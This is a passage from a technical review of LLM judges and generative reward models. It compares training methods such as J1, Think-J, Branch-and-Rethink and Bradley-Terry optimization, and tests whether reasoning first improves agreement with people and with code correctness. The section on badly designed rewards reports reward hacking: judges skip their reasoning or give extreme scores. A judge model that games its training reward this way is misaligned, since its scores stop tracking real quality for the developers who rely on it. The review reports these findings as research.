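*J1*, by researchers at Meta, uses 22,000 synthetic pairs of answers for training, with no human labels. For 17,000 of the pairs, the requests came from real chatbot users, and a model wrote the losing answer by responding to a distorted version of the request. The other 5,000 pairs are for mathematics problems, where the losing answer has a wrong result. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B with five critiques per pair.

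A comparison with EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained on the same pairs through two rounds of DPO, isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. On Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that combines human votes with pairs that have a checkable right answer, the 8B model scored 55.5% untrained, 54.1% with DPO and 59.8% with reinforcement learning. The corresponding scores for the 70B model were 65.8%, 67.9% and 69.6%.

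Within these averages, reinforcement learning helped the 70B judge much more on checkable pairs than on human votes. Its score on checkable pairs rose from 65.7% to 72.9%, including a rise from 59.6% to 66.0% on coding problems, while its score on human votes barely changed, from 65.9% to 66.3%. The 8B judge did improve on human votes, from 56.4% to 60.3%. A likely explanation is that training on pairs with a deliberately spoiled answer teaches a judge to find errors, which helps a large model little when both answers are sound and people choose by taste.

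### What happens when the reward is badly designed

A reward that depends only on the verdict does not require the judge to write a critique. When Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) removed the penalty for outputs in the wrong format in *Think Twice*, their judge began to skip the reasoning and print only the answer. Removing a similar penalty from the training of Huang and colleagues' 32B judge cut its RewardBench accuracy from 90.5% to 79.4%. In *J1*, by contrast, adding a format reward made no useful difference, perhaps because that judge already followed the format reliably.

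Attempts to reward judges for more than picking the right winner have mostly failed. Huang and colleagues had the judge score both outputs and made the reward depend on the gap between the scores. The judge learned to give extreme scores such as 0 and 100, and accuracy fell by about three points. A coarser version, in which the judge rates the strength of the preference from 1 to 3, raised the 32B model's accuracy by a point when this part of the reward had a low weight, but lowered it by about 15 points at a higher weight. Jiao and colleagues also got worse results from a scale of preference strength than from a plain right-or-wrong reward. They suggest that their judge focused on predicting the exact number instead of the winner.

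### Rewarding verdicts that survive a swap

Pairwise judges can change their verdict when the two outputs swap places, and rewarding correct verdicts does little to discourage this. If the order is random, a judge that always picks the first output is right half the time and gets an average reward of 0.5. *J1* addresses this with a consistency reward. The judge sees each pair in both orders within the same training batch and gets a reward of 1 only if it picks the right output both times, so a judge that always picks the first output gets no reward.

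These are the results for the 8B judge on PPE's checkable pairs:

| Training | Right in one order | Right in both orders | Verdict flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| One random order per pair | 58.3% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Both orders | 59.2% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Both orders, consistency reward | 58.4% | 43.9% | 28.7% |

Showing the judge both orders barely changed how often its verdict flipped when the answers were swapped. The consistency reward cut those flips by 8 points but did not improve accuracy in a single order. About 5 points of the drop came from verdicts that became right in both orders, and 3 from verdicts that became wrong in both. The paper's main results come from the version without this reward.

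### Learning to score one output from pairs

The pointwise judge in *J1* scores each output separately, so presentation order cannot bias it. It learns from the same pairs and is rewarded when it gives the preferred output the higher score. Both critiques share this reward, so the reward for each depends partly on an output the judge was not given when writing that critique. For example, a fair critique of a good output gets no reward if the judge scores the bad one higher.

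Training still helped the 8B model, which gave the better answer a higher score in 53.8% of the same PPE pairs, up from 42.9%, while ties fell from 25.1% to 9.4%. The researchers conclude that the pointwise judge beats the pairwise one, because the best pairwise version got only 43.9% of pairs right in both orders. This comparison favours the pointwise judge, which has to be right only once per pair. If a coin toss settles every tie and every flip (a pairwise verdict that changes with the order of the answers), the pointwise judge scores 58.5% and the pairwise judge 58.3%. For the 70B models, the figures are 71.9% and 72.2%. Training on the same pairs therefore seems to work about equally well for both formats, which differ mainly in whether uncertain cases appear as ties or as flips.

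Ties can still hurt results in practice. On human votes, the 70B pointwise judge scored 50.6% with one critique per answer and 65.1% when the researchers averaged the scores from 32 critiques per answer.

### Deciding what to look for

A fixed list of criteria suits some requests badly, since factual accuracy matters for a medical question but hardly at all for a poem. Liu and colleagues' DeepSeek-GRM writes its own principles instead. Their training method, self-principled critique tuning, treats the principles as part of the judge's output, so training can favour those that lead to correct verdicts. Sampling then varies the criteria as well as the critique, so repeated votes reflect a wider range of considerations. The base model was Gemma-2-27B, which, according to *J1*, DeepSeek first trained on 1.27 million judging examples and then trained with reinforcement learning on 237,000.

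*J1* scored 69.6% on PPE against 62.2% for DeepSeek-GRM, but its 70B base model already scored 65.8% with no training as a judge, so the higher score is weak evidence for the paper's claim that its recipe needs far less data. The paper also includes a better controlled test of planning, which compares a prompt that asks for a separate evaluation plan with a simpler one that asks for criteria as part of the reasoning. The resulting 8B judges scored 85.8% and 85.7% on RewardBench, and neither was consistently better on other benchmarks. A separate planning stage therefore seems unnecessary, but the test does not show whether criteria help, because both prompts asked for them.

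Jiao and colleagues argue that a judge can choose criteria and still cover all of them superficially, a problem they call "judgment diffusion". For example, a critique may give one sentence each to accuracy, style, safety and clarity, and miss the one line of code that fails. Their method, Branch-and-Rethink, has two turns. In the first, the judge picks a few of nine possible criteria and notes suspected problems in each output. In the second, it rereads the outputs with those problems in mind and names a winner. On one benchmark, the judge picked 2.5 criteria on average and chose the criterion for implementation skill in 94% of coding cases.

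The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B with GRPO on a mixture of four preference datasets, including one of 80,000 general pairs and one of 10,000 mathematics pairs. The reward is 0 for a correct verdict, −10 for a wrong one and −100 for a malformed output. Both turns receive a reward based on the final verdict because no labels exist for good choices of criteria. Estimating a separate reward for the first turn nearly doubled the computation required and made training unstable.

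Removing the second turn lowered the 14B judge's score on RMB, one of three benchmarks in the study, by 3.7 points. Keeping both turns but removing the choice of criteria, so that the second turn was only a general request to re-evaluate, lowered scores by up to 2.8 points. This suggests that a second reading helps more when the judge has something specific to check. Accuracy peaked at two turns and fell with three and four, possibly because the judge started to find faults that were not there. With two turns, the 8B judge takes 9.5 seconds per comparison, compared with 5.1 seconds for a single-turn judge of similar size.

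### Bringing back the Bradley-Terry probability

A reward of 1 or 0 treats a human preference like the answer to a sum. Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, object that this discards the probabilities that make scalar training reliable. Their judge critiques each output separately and then answers the question "Is this response good?", with the probability of "yes" as the score. Let p⁺ be the average of this probability over all the critiques the judge might write of the preferred output, and p⁻ the same average for the rejected one. Taking these averages as the strengths in the Bradley-Terry model gives

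P(preferred output wins) = p⁺ / (p⁺ + p⁻)

The averaging has to happen before the logarithm in the loss. Suppose two critiques of the preferred output give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the rejected output always gets 0.5. The average p⁺ is 0.5, so the predicted chance of winning is one half and the loss is 0.69. Computing a loss for each critique and then averaging gives 1.12. Critic-RM's training averages the losses in this way. Feng and colleagues instead estimate the gradient of the correct loss from samples:

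gradient = −[p⁻ / (p⁺ + p⁻)] × (gradient of ln p⁺ − gradient of ln p⁻)

As in scalar training, the factor in square brackets is the probability that the judge currently assigns to the wrong outcome. A pair has a weight of 0.1 if p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.1, and a weight of 0.9 if the values are reversed, so training concentrates on pairs that the judge still gets wrong.

Each critique's share of the credit is its "yes" probability divided by the sum of those probabilities across all critiques of the same output. Four critiques of the preferred output with probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 get shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The researchers use these shares as the rewards in GRPO, which makes favourable critiques more likely for the preferred output and less likely for the rejected one. Because the shares vary with the probabilities, the judge can learn from a pair even when every critique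 would lead to the same verdict.

The experiments used 14,000 to 20,000 pairs per task, four critiques per output, and Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With Llama-3.2-3B, the method reached 70.5% on pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, 61.4% on instruction following and 81.6% on mathematics. Without the factor in square brackets, it reached 59.1%, 58.5% and 62.1%.

The ablation does not quite establish Feng and colleagues' conclusion that this factor is what earlier reinforcement learning methods lacked. Without the factor, the training loss becomes ln p⁻ − ln p⁺, which has no lower limit, so the model can keep reducing it by pushing p⁻ towards zero on pairs it has already learned. Ordinary GRPO with rewards of 1 and 0 does not have this problem.

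Their direct comparison with pairwise GRPO is more relevant. With Qwen2.5-7B, their method scored 70.4%, 61.4% and 85.4% on the three tasks, while GRPO scored 64.7%, 52.2% and 53.7%. But a GRPO score near 50% on mathematics is hard to reconcile with *J1*, where pairwise GRPO raised an 8B judge from 62.9% to 70.0% on a different set of mathematics pairs. The GRPO baseline had no imitation stage, but that may not explain its low score, since Huang and colleagues' Llama judge gained 12 points on RewardBench without one. The size of the advantage will remain uncertain until someone tests both methods on the same pairs, with a GRPO judge that performs as well as these two did.

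## Whether reasoning first improves agreement with people

A trained generative reward model usually beats the model it started from, but the improvement may come from the training rather than the critiques. To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers have to compare judges that differ in little else, and few studies of general text do this.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A judge that reasons before scoring and one that doesn't should be compared using the same base model, because a strong base model can account for much of a result, as in *J1*'s lead over DeepSeek-GRM. Both should also be trained on the same labels, since cleaner data, or more of it, helps any method. Pairwise judges should be tested on each pair in both orders.

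Computation at test time is harder to equalise. A reasoning judge may write hundreds of words before its verdict, so the judge it is compared with should get a similar amount of computation, for example through repeated votes or a larger model. Researchers should count the tokens (word pieces) a judge actually writes, because the reasoning setting a developer chooses is a poor guide to that number. In *ReasonLab* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, models on a medium setting wrote 590 to 1,611 tokens of reasoning per question, 7% to 20% of what the setting allowed.

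Papers also say "reasoning helps" based on comparisons that measure different things. Turning reasoning on and off in the same judge measures the effect of the reasoning itself. Training a generative and a scalar model on the same pairs helps a developer choose which to build, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two also differ in their training loss and in how they produce a score. Comparing a large prompted chatbot with a small trained reward model mostly measures differences in size and training.

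Benchmark tables often compare models that differ in type, size and training data all at once. *RightDiff* (2026), for example, compares its generative reward model with prompted chatbots such as GPT-4o, scalar models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and generative models trained on other data. This comparison can show which model is most accurate, but it can't show whether reasoning caused the higher accuracy.

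### Why reasoning might help

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a scalar model has to compress many qualities into one number:

r(x, y) ≈ w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_n z_n

Each z is a quality of the output, such as accuracy or tone, and each w is its weight in people's preferences. The label records only which output people preferred, so the model has to infer from many examples which quality decided each comparison. If correct answers in the training data also tend to be longer, it may learn to reward length. Qualities that take several steps to check, such as whether a proof holds, are especially hard to learn this way.

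A judge that works through a proof in writing can find a mistake directly. But if its training rewards only the verdict, it is still unclear to the judge why people preferred one output. If this argument is right, reasoning first should improve agreement with people a lot where the judge can check the answer step by step, and less where it has to guess people's tastes.

### The same judge with reasoning on and off

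Qwen3 models suit this test because users can switch their reasoning on or off. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen3 models (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters) on RewardBench. They used the same prompt in both modes and showed every pair of responses in both orders. The sampling settings differed slightly because the researchers followed the developer's recommendation for each mode.

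They also gave the non-reasoning judge other kinds of help. These are the accuracies for the 4B model, with computing relative to the plain judge:

| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Mean | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 1.0 |
| Vote over three samples | 96.1% | 61.7% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 80.0% | 3.0 |
| Seven solved examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 83.6% | 8.2 |
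| Rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| Reasoning | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 89.7% | 1.8 |

Reasoning raised the mean by 10.5 points with 1.8 times the computing, while voting raised it by less than a point with 3 times the computing, so extra computing alone doesn't explain the improvement. The increase in computing is small because both judges read the same long prompt, and this reading counts toward the total. The delay probably grows by more than 1.8 times, since a model reads a prompt in parallel but writes its reasoning one token at a time.

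Nearly 90% of the gain came from the Chat Hard and Reasoning categories. Reasoning covers mathematics and code, and many Chat Hard pairs match a correct answer with an attractive wrong one. Accuracy on ordinary chat hardly improved, but the judge already got 95% of those pairs right, so this is weak evidence about whether reasoning helps with judgments of taste. On safety, where the label depends on a policy about what to refuse, a written rubric worked better than reasoning.

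The smaller judges gained about 10 points too, but the 0.6B model still got fewer than half of the Chat Hard and Safety pairs right. Reasoning removed about half of the 4B model's errors, a third of the 1.7B model's and a fifth of the 0.6B model's.

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) tested paired Qwen3 judges of up to 8 billion parameters on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. It found that larger judges have less room to improve because they are already more accurate without reasoning. The paper compares each gain in accuracy with the ratio of tokens used but does not equalise compute, so the three-sample vote remains the more direct control for it.

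Asking a model to reason first works much less well if it has not learned to do so. Huang and colleagues found that asking Llama-3-8B to reason first lowered its accuracy on RewardBench from 68.8% to 58.8%. Qwen2.5-7B scored about the same either way, at 77.4% and 77.5%. Qwen3's developers had trained it to reason at length, which probably explains much of the difference. How researchers read the score also matters. When Wang and colleagues used expected scores, judges that skipped the critique did better in most of their comparisons.

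Training on the target task can also narrow the gap. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 judges, both with and without reasoning, on preference labels from another model, gpt-oss-120b. Reasoning generally helped the original models, but it helped much less after fine-tuning. A judge that has already learned a particular set of preferences may need less written reasoning to apply them. The result concerns agreement with gpt-oss-120b rather than with people, but it still suggests that the 10-point gain for untrained Qwen3 judges is a poor estimate of what a developer would gain after training.

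### What happens when judges stop explaining

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed explanations from a wider range of judges. Their benchmark, SAGE, uses no human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and a judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders. One measure is the share of pairs where the two orders give conflicting verdicts. The other is the number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a coherent ranking, which is impossible if, for example, a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

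Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy pairs, while a single model wrote all six answers used in the hard pairs, as in best-of-N selection. The researchers tested 13 judges with a prompt that asked for an explanation before the verdict, then with one that allowed only the verdict.

Without explanations, ten of the 13 judges became less consistent on the easy pairs, but the average rate of conflicting verdicts rose only from 14.7% to 16.6%. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite account for most of that increase. On the hard pairs, seven judges got worse and six got better. The average rose from 41.3% to 43.6%, but some judges changed much more. Qwen3-30B's rate rose from 41.3% to 64.9%, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 46.7% to 34.9%.

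SAGE concludes that weaker models need explanations on hard pairs and top models don't. But GPT-4o-mini, one of the weaker judges, also improved without explanations, from 50.2% to 41.7%. The experiment may also understate the value of reasoning, because some models tested, such as DeepSeek-R1, reason internally before they answer. The second prompt stopped them from explaining the verdict but may not have stopped that reasoning.

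Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning setting from low to high made it more consistent. Writing a rubric once per question and using it for every pair cut conflicting verdicts by 16.1%. The researchers believe that judges otherwise change their criteria from one pair to the next. If so, writing a new critique for each pair can itself cause inconsistency.

Consistency is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would be perfectly consistent. Among the 13 judges, those with higher rates of conflicting verdicts also tended to have higher error rates on RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But this correlation compares different judges, so it doesn't show that a prompt that makes one judge more consistent also makes it more accurate.

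The study also tested 20 graduate students on a sample of 50 questions, showing the two orders of each pair to different people. Their verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. The researchers take this as evidence that human judgment is unstable, but it measures disagreement between people, not whether one person would change their mind. Still, on the hard pairs, ten of the 13 judges contradicted themselves more often than two different people contradicted each other.

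### Generative and scalar models trained on the same pairs

Ankner and colleagues reported that adding a critique to a scalar model improved accuracy on RewardBench by about 5 points. Huang and colleagues could not reproduce this advantage. They trained several kinds of reward model from the same base models on two datasets: HH-RLHF, which records human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and HelpSteer2-Preference. These are the overall RewardBench scores:

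| Base model and data | Scalar | Own critique, then scalar head | DeepSeek-R1 critique, then scalar head | Think-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, HH-RLHF | 79.7% | 80.4% | 80.7% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | 83.9% | 80.6% | 82.2% | 84.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HH-RLHF | 79.0% | 77.2% | 76.0% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer2 | 77.3% | 77.3% | 75.6% | 85.3% |

The two methods that feed a critique to a scalar head beat the plain scalar model in two of eight comparisons, tied in one and lost in five. Huang and colleagues suggest that the critiques add noise to the scoring. Alternatively, their versions of these rival methods may have been less well tuned than the originals. The originals' results depended heavily on details such as the source of the critiques used to train the head.

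Think-J, which reasons before naming a winner, beat the scalar model every time, but once by only 0.2 points. That lead is too small to be meaningful, because the researchers reported the better of two training methods for Think-J in each comparison. Think-J's training also included critiques from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Only the 8-point lead with Qwen2.5-7B on HelpSteer2 is clearly more than these advantages could easily explain.

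Some of the scores by category count against the argument that reasoning helps most when answers can be checked. With Llama-3-8B and HelpSteer2, the plain scalar model got 91.8% of the Reasoning pairs right and Think-J only 77.8%, while Think-J was ahead on chat and safety. The scalar model may have done better on Reasoning because many of RewardBench's mathematics pairs set a human-written solution against a wrong one from a model, so it can pick the winner by style without checking the mathematics. However, with Qwen2.5-7B and the same data, the scalar model got only 61.4% of the Reasoning pairs right.

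Huang and colleagues also split HH-RLHF into four groups by data quality. Scalar models matched or beat Think-J on the two best groups, but did worse than random guessing after training on the worst ones, while Think-J stayed fairly stable. The researchers call this robustness, which is fair if the low-quality labels are mistakes. But they measured quality by how strongly another reward model favoured the human choice, so a "low-quality" pair may also record a real but unusual preference. A judge that resists such labels is therefore less influenced by those preferences as well as by errors.

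Feng, He and colleagues found a larger disadvantage for generative models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained four base models on pairs covering helpfulness and harmlessness, instruction following, and mathematics. For every combination of task and base model, the plain scalar model beat both the pairwise and the pointwise judges trained with GRPO. The pairwise judges trailed by 2 to 6 points on helpfulness and harmlessness, 6 to 10 on instruction following, and 26 to 31 on mathematics.

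The mathematics result looks more like failed training than evidence against reasoning. Several of these judges scored exactly 50.0% because the researchers raised any lower score to 50%. They attribute these low scores mainly to badly formatted outputs. To check whether their own GRPO training was to blame, they tested RM-R1, a generative reward model that another team had trained from Qwen2.5-7B with imitation and reinforcement learning. RM-R1 scored 55.0% on mathematics and 62.7% on helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 84.5% and 67.9% for the scalar model, and further training on the new pairs barely helped. The poor results therefore don't come only from a weak baseline, although RM-R1 does much better on other benchmarks.

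Their own method, which trains reasoning with the Bradley-Terry probability, beat the scalar model in all twelve comparisons:

| Base model | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.1% → 68.5% | 57.0% → 58.7% | 76.3% → 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% → 70.4% | 58.7% → 60.1% | 84.5% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.2% → 70.5% | 58.7% → 61.4% | 77.2% → 81.6% |
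| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.4% → 72.2% | 63.4% → 65.2% | 80.4% → 84.2% |

Each cell gives the scalar model's accuracy and then the reasoning model's. (For Qwen2.5-7B, the paper's shorter table lists 61.4% on instruction following and 85.4% on mathematics, without explaining the difference.) Both models have the same base and training pairs, but the reasoning model uses more compute at test time. The average gain is 5.1 points on mathematics, 2.5 on helpfulness and harmlessness, and 1.9 on instruction following. With only 784 to 1,000 test pairs per task, chance could explain a gain of one or two points for a single model, but it is less likely to explain gains on all four.

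Critiques from an untrained model also helped little here. The researchers had Llama-3.2-3B write the critiques in advance and trained a scalar model to read them. Accuracy rose by 0.9 points on instruction following and mathematics and fell by 0.1 on helpfulness and harmlessness. In this experiment, reasoning clearly helped only when the model learned to reason and score together.

### Comparisons across published models

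Jiao and colleagues compared Branch-and-Rethink with about two dozen published models, averaging each model's accuracy on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. The models differ in base model, size and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, but it shows that writing a critique first doesn't guarantee higher accuracy.

The best scalar model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 78.8%. Five judges that write a short critique averaged between 71.9% and 77.7%. The Skywork team's 8B scalar model scored 77.5%, slightly more than the team's 70B critic, which scored 76.9%.

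Scores vary more among models trained to reason at length. JudgeLRM-7B scored 64.3%, lower than every scalar model tested, while the 32B versions of RM-R1 scored over 81%. The 7B RM-R1 averaged 73.9%, the same as the scalar InternLM2-7B-Reward, but took 5.1 seconds per comparison, 340 times as long as the scalar model's 0.015 seconds.

Jiao and colleagues conclude that reasoning produces clear gains only in models above 14 billion parameters. Their 8B model, which averaged 82.6%, is a counterexample, though it is built on the newer Qwen3. It beat the 70B scalar model by 3.8 points but took 38 times as long, so a developer who needs millions of scores for reinforcement learning might reasonably choose the scalar model.

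The advantage of reasoning also depends on the benchmark. On RewardBench, the best scalar model scored 95.1% and no reasoning model exceeded 93.8%. On RM-Bench, which pairs correct answers with subtly wrong ones and varies their style, the best scalar model scored 70.9% and the best reasoning model scored 85.9%.

### Checkable answers and human taste

Reasoning first usually helps more when an answer can be checked. It helped Qwen3 most on mathematics, code and misleading answers, and it helped the models of Feng, He and colleagues twice as much on mathematics as on human preferences. *J1*'s training also improved its 70B judge mainly on pairs whose answers can be checked.

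Reasoning may help less with taste partly because people agree less about it, which limits how well any model can match them. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If the labels for helpfulness and harmlessness are about as noisy, a scalar model that predicts 68% of them can gain only a few more points. On mathematics, where one answer is right, a model that starts at 80% can still gain 20 points.

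Some apparent gains on open-ended tasks may also reflect the preferences of language-model judges rather than those of people. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories written by reasoning and non-reasoning models. People preferred the reasoning model's story in 55.2% of comparisons, with large differences between individuals, while a panel of language-model judges preferred it in 98.3%. If the panel's few exceptions were unrelated to people's choices, it would agree with a person about 55% of the time. Shorter sentences were also more strongly associated with higher scores from the judges than from people.

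The experiment varied whether the writer reasoned, not whether the judge did, so it doesn't show that reasoning causes the bias. It does show that testing judges on another model's labels can be misleading, because a judge that had the same preferences as the panel would score very well on the panel's labels but close to chance on people's.

### What to expect for code and images

Based on these results, reasoning should help more with finding faults than with judging appeal. For code, a judge can trace a function line by line and find that a loop stops one step early. For images, it can check whether the picture has the three cats and correctly spelled sign that the request asked for. The gains should be smaller when both programs work, or both images match the request, and people choose between them by style.

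Any gains from reasoning first should also depend on what the judge can perceive, which was not a problem in the text benchmarks. Reasoning can't recover a detail the judge missed, and the judge may argue convincingly from a wrong observation.

A scalar model trained on enough human choices should therefore remain competitive with a reasoning judge at predicting which images people prefer, especially if the judge is small or has not been trained on the task. A fair test would train both from the same vision-language model on the same human labels, and report accuracy separately for image pairs with a visible fault and pairs that differ only in style.

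## Code judged from its text

Many judges read source code without running it. This takes little compute and works for code that is hard to run, such as a single file from a large project. A judge may have to predict whether the code is correct or which of two versions a developer would choose. Unit tests can usually check correctness, but a developer's choice also depends on clarity, brevity and how well the new code fits the surrounding file, so that label has to come from the developer. Benchmarks for code judges use both kinds of label, and a high score on one kind is weak evidence of a high score on the other.

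### Correctness without running the code

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,352 pairs built from programming-contest problems and labelled by correctness rather than human preference. In most pairs, the judge chooses between two solutions or two bug repairs, only one of which passes every unit test. In the rest, it chooses the test case with the right expected output.

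The researchers tested 26 judges. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and guessing would score 50%. These are some of the averages over the three tasks:

| Judge | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Long reasoning | 82.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Long reasoning | 79.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Long reasoning | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Long reasoning | 65.6% |
| RM-R1-32B | Long reasoning, then trained as a judge | 62.6% |
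| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Short reasoning, specialised in code | 57.2% |
| Self-Taught-70B | Short reasoning, trained as a judge | 56.4% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | Scalar, trained on code pairs | 55.3% |

Models trained to reason at length did best. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, scored 10 points higher than Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a code-specialised model of the same family and size. Even the weaker general chatbots reasoned first, because the prompt told them to write their own solution before comparing the two candidates. As with Llama-3-8B on general text, prompting a model to reason seems a poor substitute for training it to do so.

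RM-R1, which was trained as a judge, scored 5 points below the reasoning model it was built from. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this training contained too little code and focused on general human preferences. The two models also used different prompts, which may account for part of the gap.

Pairwise judging worked much better than pointwise judging here. When ten reasoning models graded each solution from 1 to 5, between 37% and 60% of pairs tied. Qwen3-14B, for example, graded the correct solution higher in 45.5% of pairs, graded the wrong one higher in 7.6%, and tied on the other 46.9%. With ties settled by coin toss, Qwen3-14B would score 68.9%, below the 72.4% it scored in pairwise judging. Across the ten models, pairwise judging leads by 3 to 22 points when ties are settled this way.

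In *J1*, the two formats performed about equally after this adjustment, but *J1*'s pointwise judge had learned from pairs to score the better output higher. Jiang and colleagues prompted models without such training. A five-point grade is also a poor fit for correctness, because a solution either passes the tests or fails them. The probability of "yes" might have worked better as a score, but this comparison used only the grades the models wrote.

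Some judges also seem to rely on more than the program itself. On the code-generation pairs, 12 judges averaged 69.3% when they saw the code without comments, 70.3% with comments and 71.4% with the full response, including any explanation around the code. Comments don't change what a program does, but a judge can use them to infer what the programmer intended. The gains from the extra text are small, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse with the full response than with the code alone.

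### Judges that reject correct code

Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure how strict a judge is, because the judge only has to rank one solution above the other. Strictness matters when the judge must approve or reject a single program. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models a written requirement and one implementation, and asked whether the implementation met the requirement. Each task had a correct version and a buggy one.

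On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no. That share rose to 58.5% when the prompt also asked for an explanation, and to 73.2% when the prompt asked for a fix as well. Asking for an explanation cut the share of buggy programs GPT-4o accepted from 2.4% to zero, but its overall accuracy fell from 86% to 71%.

GPT-4o gave its verdict before the explanation, so this result doesn't show that reasoning first makes judges worse. The change must come from the prompt. Asking a model to explain and repair faults may imply that there are some. The effect also varies by model. When they had to explain, Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected slightly fewer correct programs, while Mistral Small rejected fewer correct programs and accepted more buggy ones.

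### Predicting what developers choose

Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, tested judges on choices that people made while using coding tools. Their framework, TRACE, covers three tasks, with 500 choices for each:

- **Completions.** The data come from *Copilot Arena* (2025), an extension for the code editor VS Code that shows developers two suggestions from different models as they work. The researchers kept only cases where the developer took the second suggestion, because people may accept the first without reading the other.
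- **Instructed edits.** A developer highlights some code, describes a change and picks one of two edited versions.
- **Chat.** A user asks a coding question on the Chatbot Arena website and picks one of two replies. The researchers kept single-turn requests where both replies contained code in the same language.

The 13 judges were seven general models, four models trained as judges and two small scalar reward models. All except the scalar models had to compare the two options in a short explanation and then name a winner, with no ties allowed.

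Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The paper's main measure, called order-consistent accuracy here, is the share of verdicts that match the developer's choice after dropping every pair where the verdict flipped. The best results on this measure were 68.1% for completions, 56.1% for edits and 67.4% for chat. Raw accuracy is lower because it keeps all 500 pairs and counts every flip as an error. The published percentages imply that Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 408 completion pairs and was right on 278 of them, which makes its order-consistent accuracy 68.1% and its raw accuracy 55.6%.

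Neither measure is ideal for comparing judges. Order-consistent accuracy lets a judge skip the pairs it finds hard, while raw accuracy treats a flip as worse than a guess. The last column below gives half credit for each flip, as if a coin toss had settled it:

| Task and judge | Consistent pairs | Order-consistent accuracy | Raw accuracy | Flips settled by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions, Claude Sonnet 4 | 408 | 68.1% | 55.6% | 64.8% |
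| Edits, Skywork Critic 70B | 285 | 56.1% | 32.0% | 53.5% |
| Chat, Atla Selene 1 70B | 181 | 67.4% | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Chat, GPT-5 mini | 439 | 65.6% | 57.6% | 63.7% |

Atla Selene had the best chat result, but it rests on barely a third of the pairs. Most chat prompts were too long for Atla Selene, so it often received only part of the text. GPT-5 mini scored nearly as well on more than twice as many pairs and is the better judge for most purposes. On edits, the best of the 13 judges scored 56.1% on 285 pairs. This is hard to distinguish from chance, since guessing on that many pairs would often produce a result within 6 points of 50%.

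Long reasoning made no clear difference in predicting developers' choices. With flips settled by coin toss, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o all scored between 60% and 61% on chat, although GPT-4o does not reason at length. On completions, GPT-5 scored 61.0% and Llama-3.1-70B, which also does not reason at length, scored 59.0%. Claude Sonnet 4 judged about 80% of CodeJudgeBench's pairs correctly, but its best result on developers' choices was 65%. This fits the expectation that reasoning helps more with finding faults than with predicting taste, although the two benchmarks differ in many other ways.

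The scalar models did poorly too. The better one, GRM-Gemma-2B, scored 60.8% on completions, but this figure is probably too high. It was right on 54.6% of the prompts that fitted its context window and on all 68 longer prompts, which the researchers had to truncate. The developer always chose the second suggestion in this dataset, so defaulting to that suggestion on unreadable prompts could explain the perfect score. The two models have only 0.4 and 2 billion parameters, so their results don't show how a large scalar model would compare with a judge that writes critiques.

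### How well other developers predict the choice

Mittal and colleagues also measured how often the majority of a group of human annotators agreed with the original user, using 30 examples per task. The majority agreed with the user on 25 completion examples (83.3%), 20 edit examples (66.7%) and 21 chat examples (70.0%). With samples this small, the margin of error is roughly 15 points either way. On chat, the human majority and the best order-consistent accuracy differ by 2.6 points, which is less than one example out of 30.

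The paper reports larger gaps, such as 12.4 points for chat, because it compares the human figures with the judges' raw accuracy, which penalises flips. The annotators had no equivalent test. A majority also averages out individual quirks, so it should do better than a single developer. The evidence is strongest for completions, where people lead by 15 points even on the measure more favourable to the judges. On edits and chat, people who don't know the user's project may also find the choice hard to predict.

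### Where judges and developers put different weight

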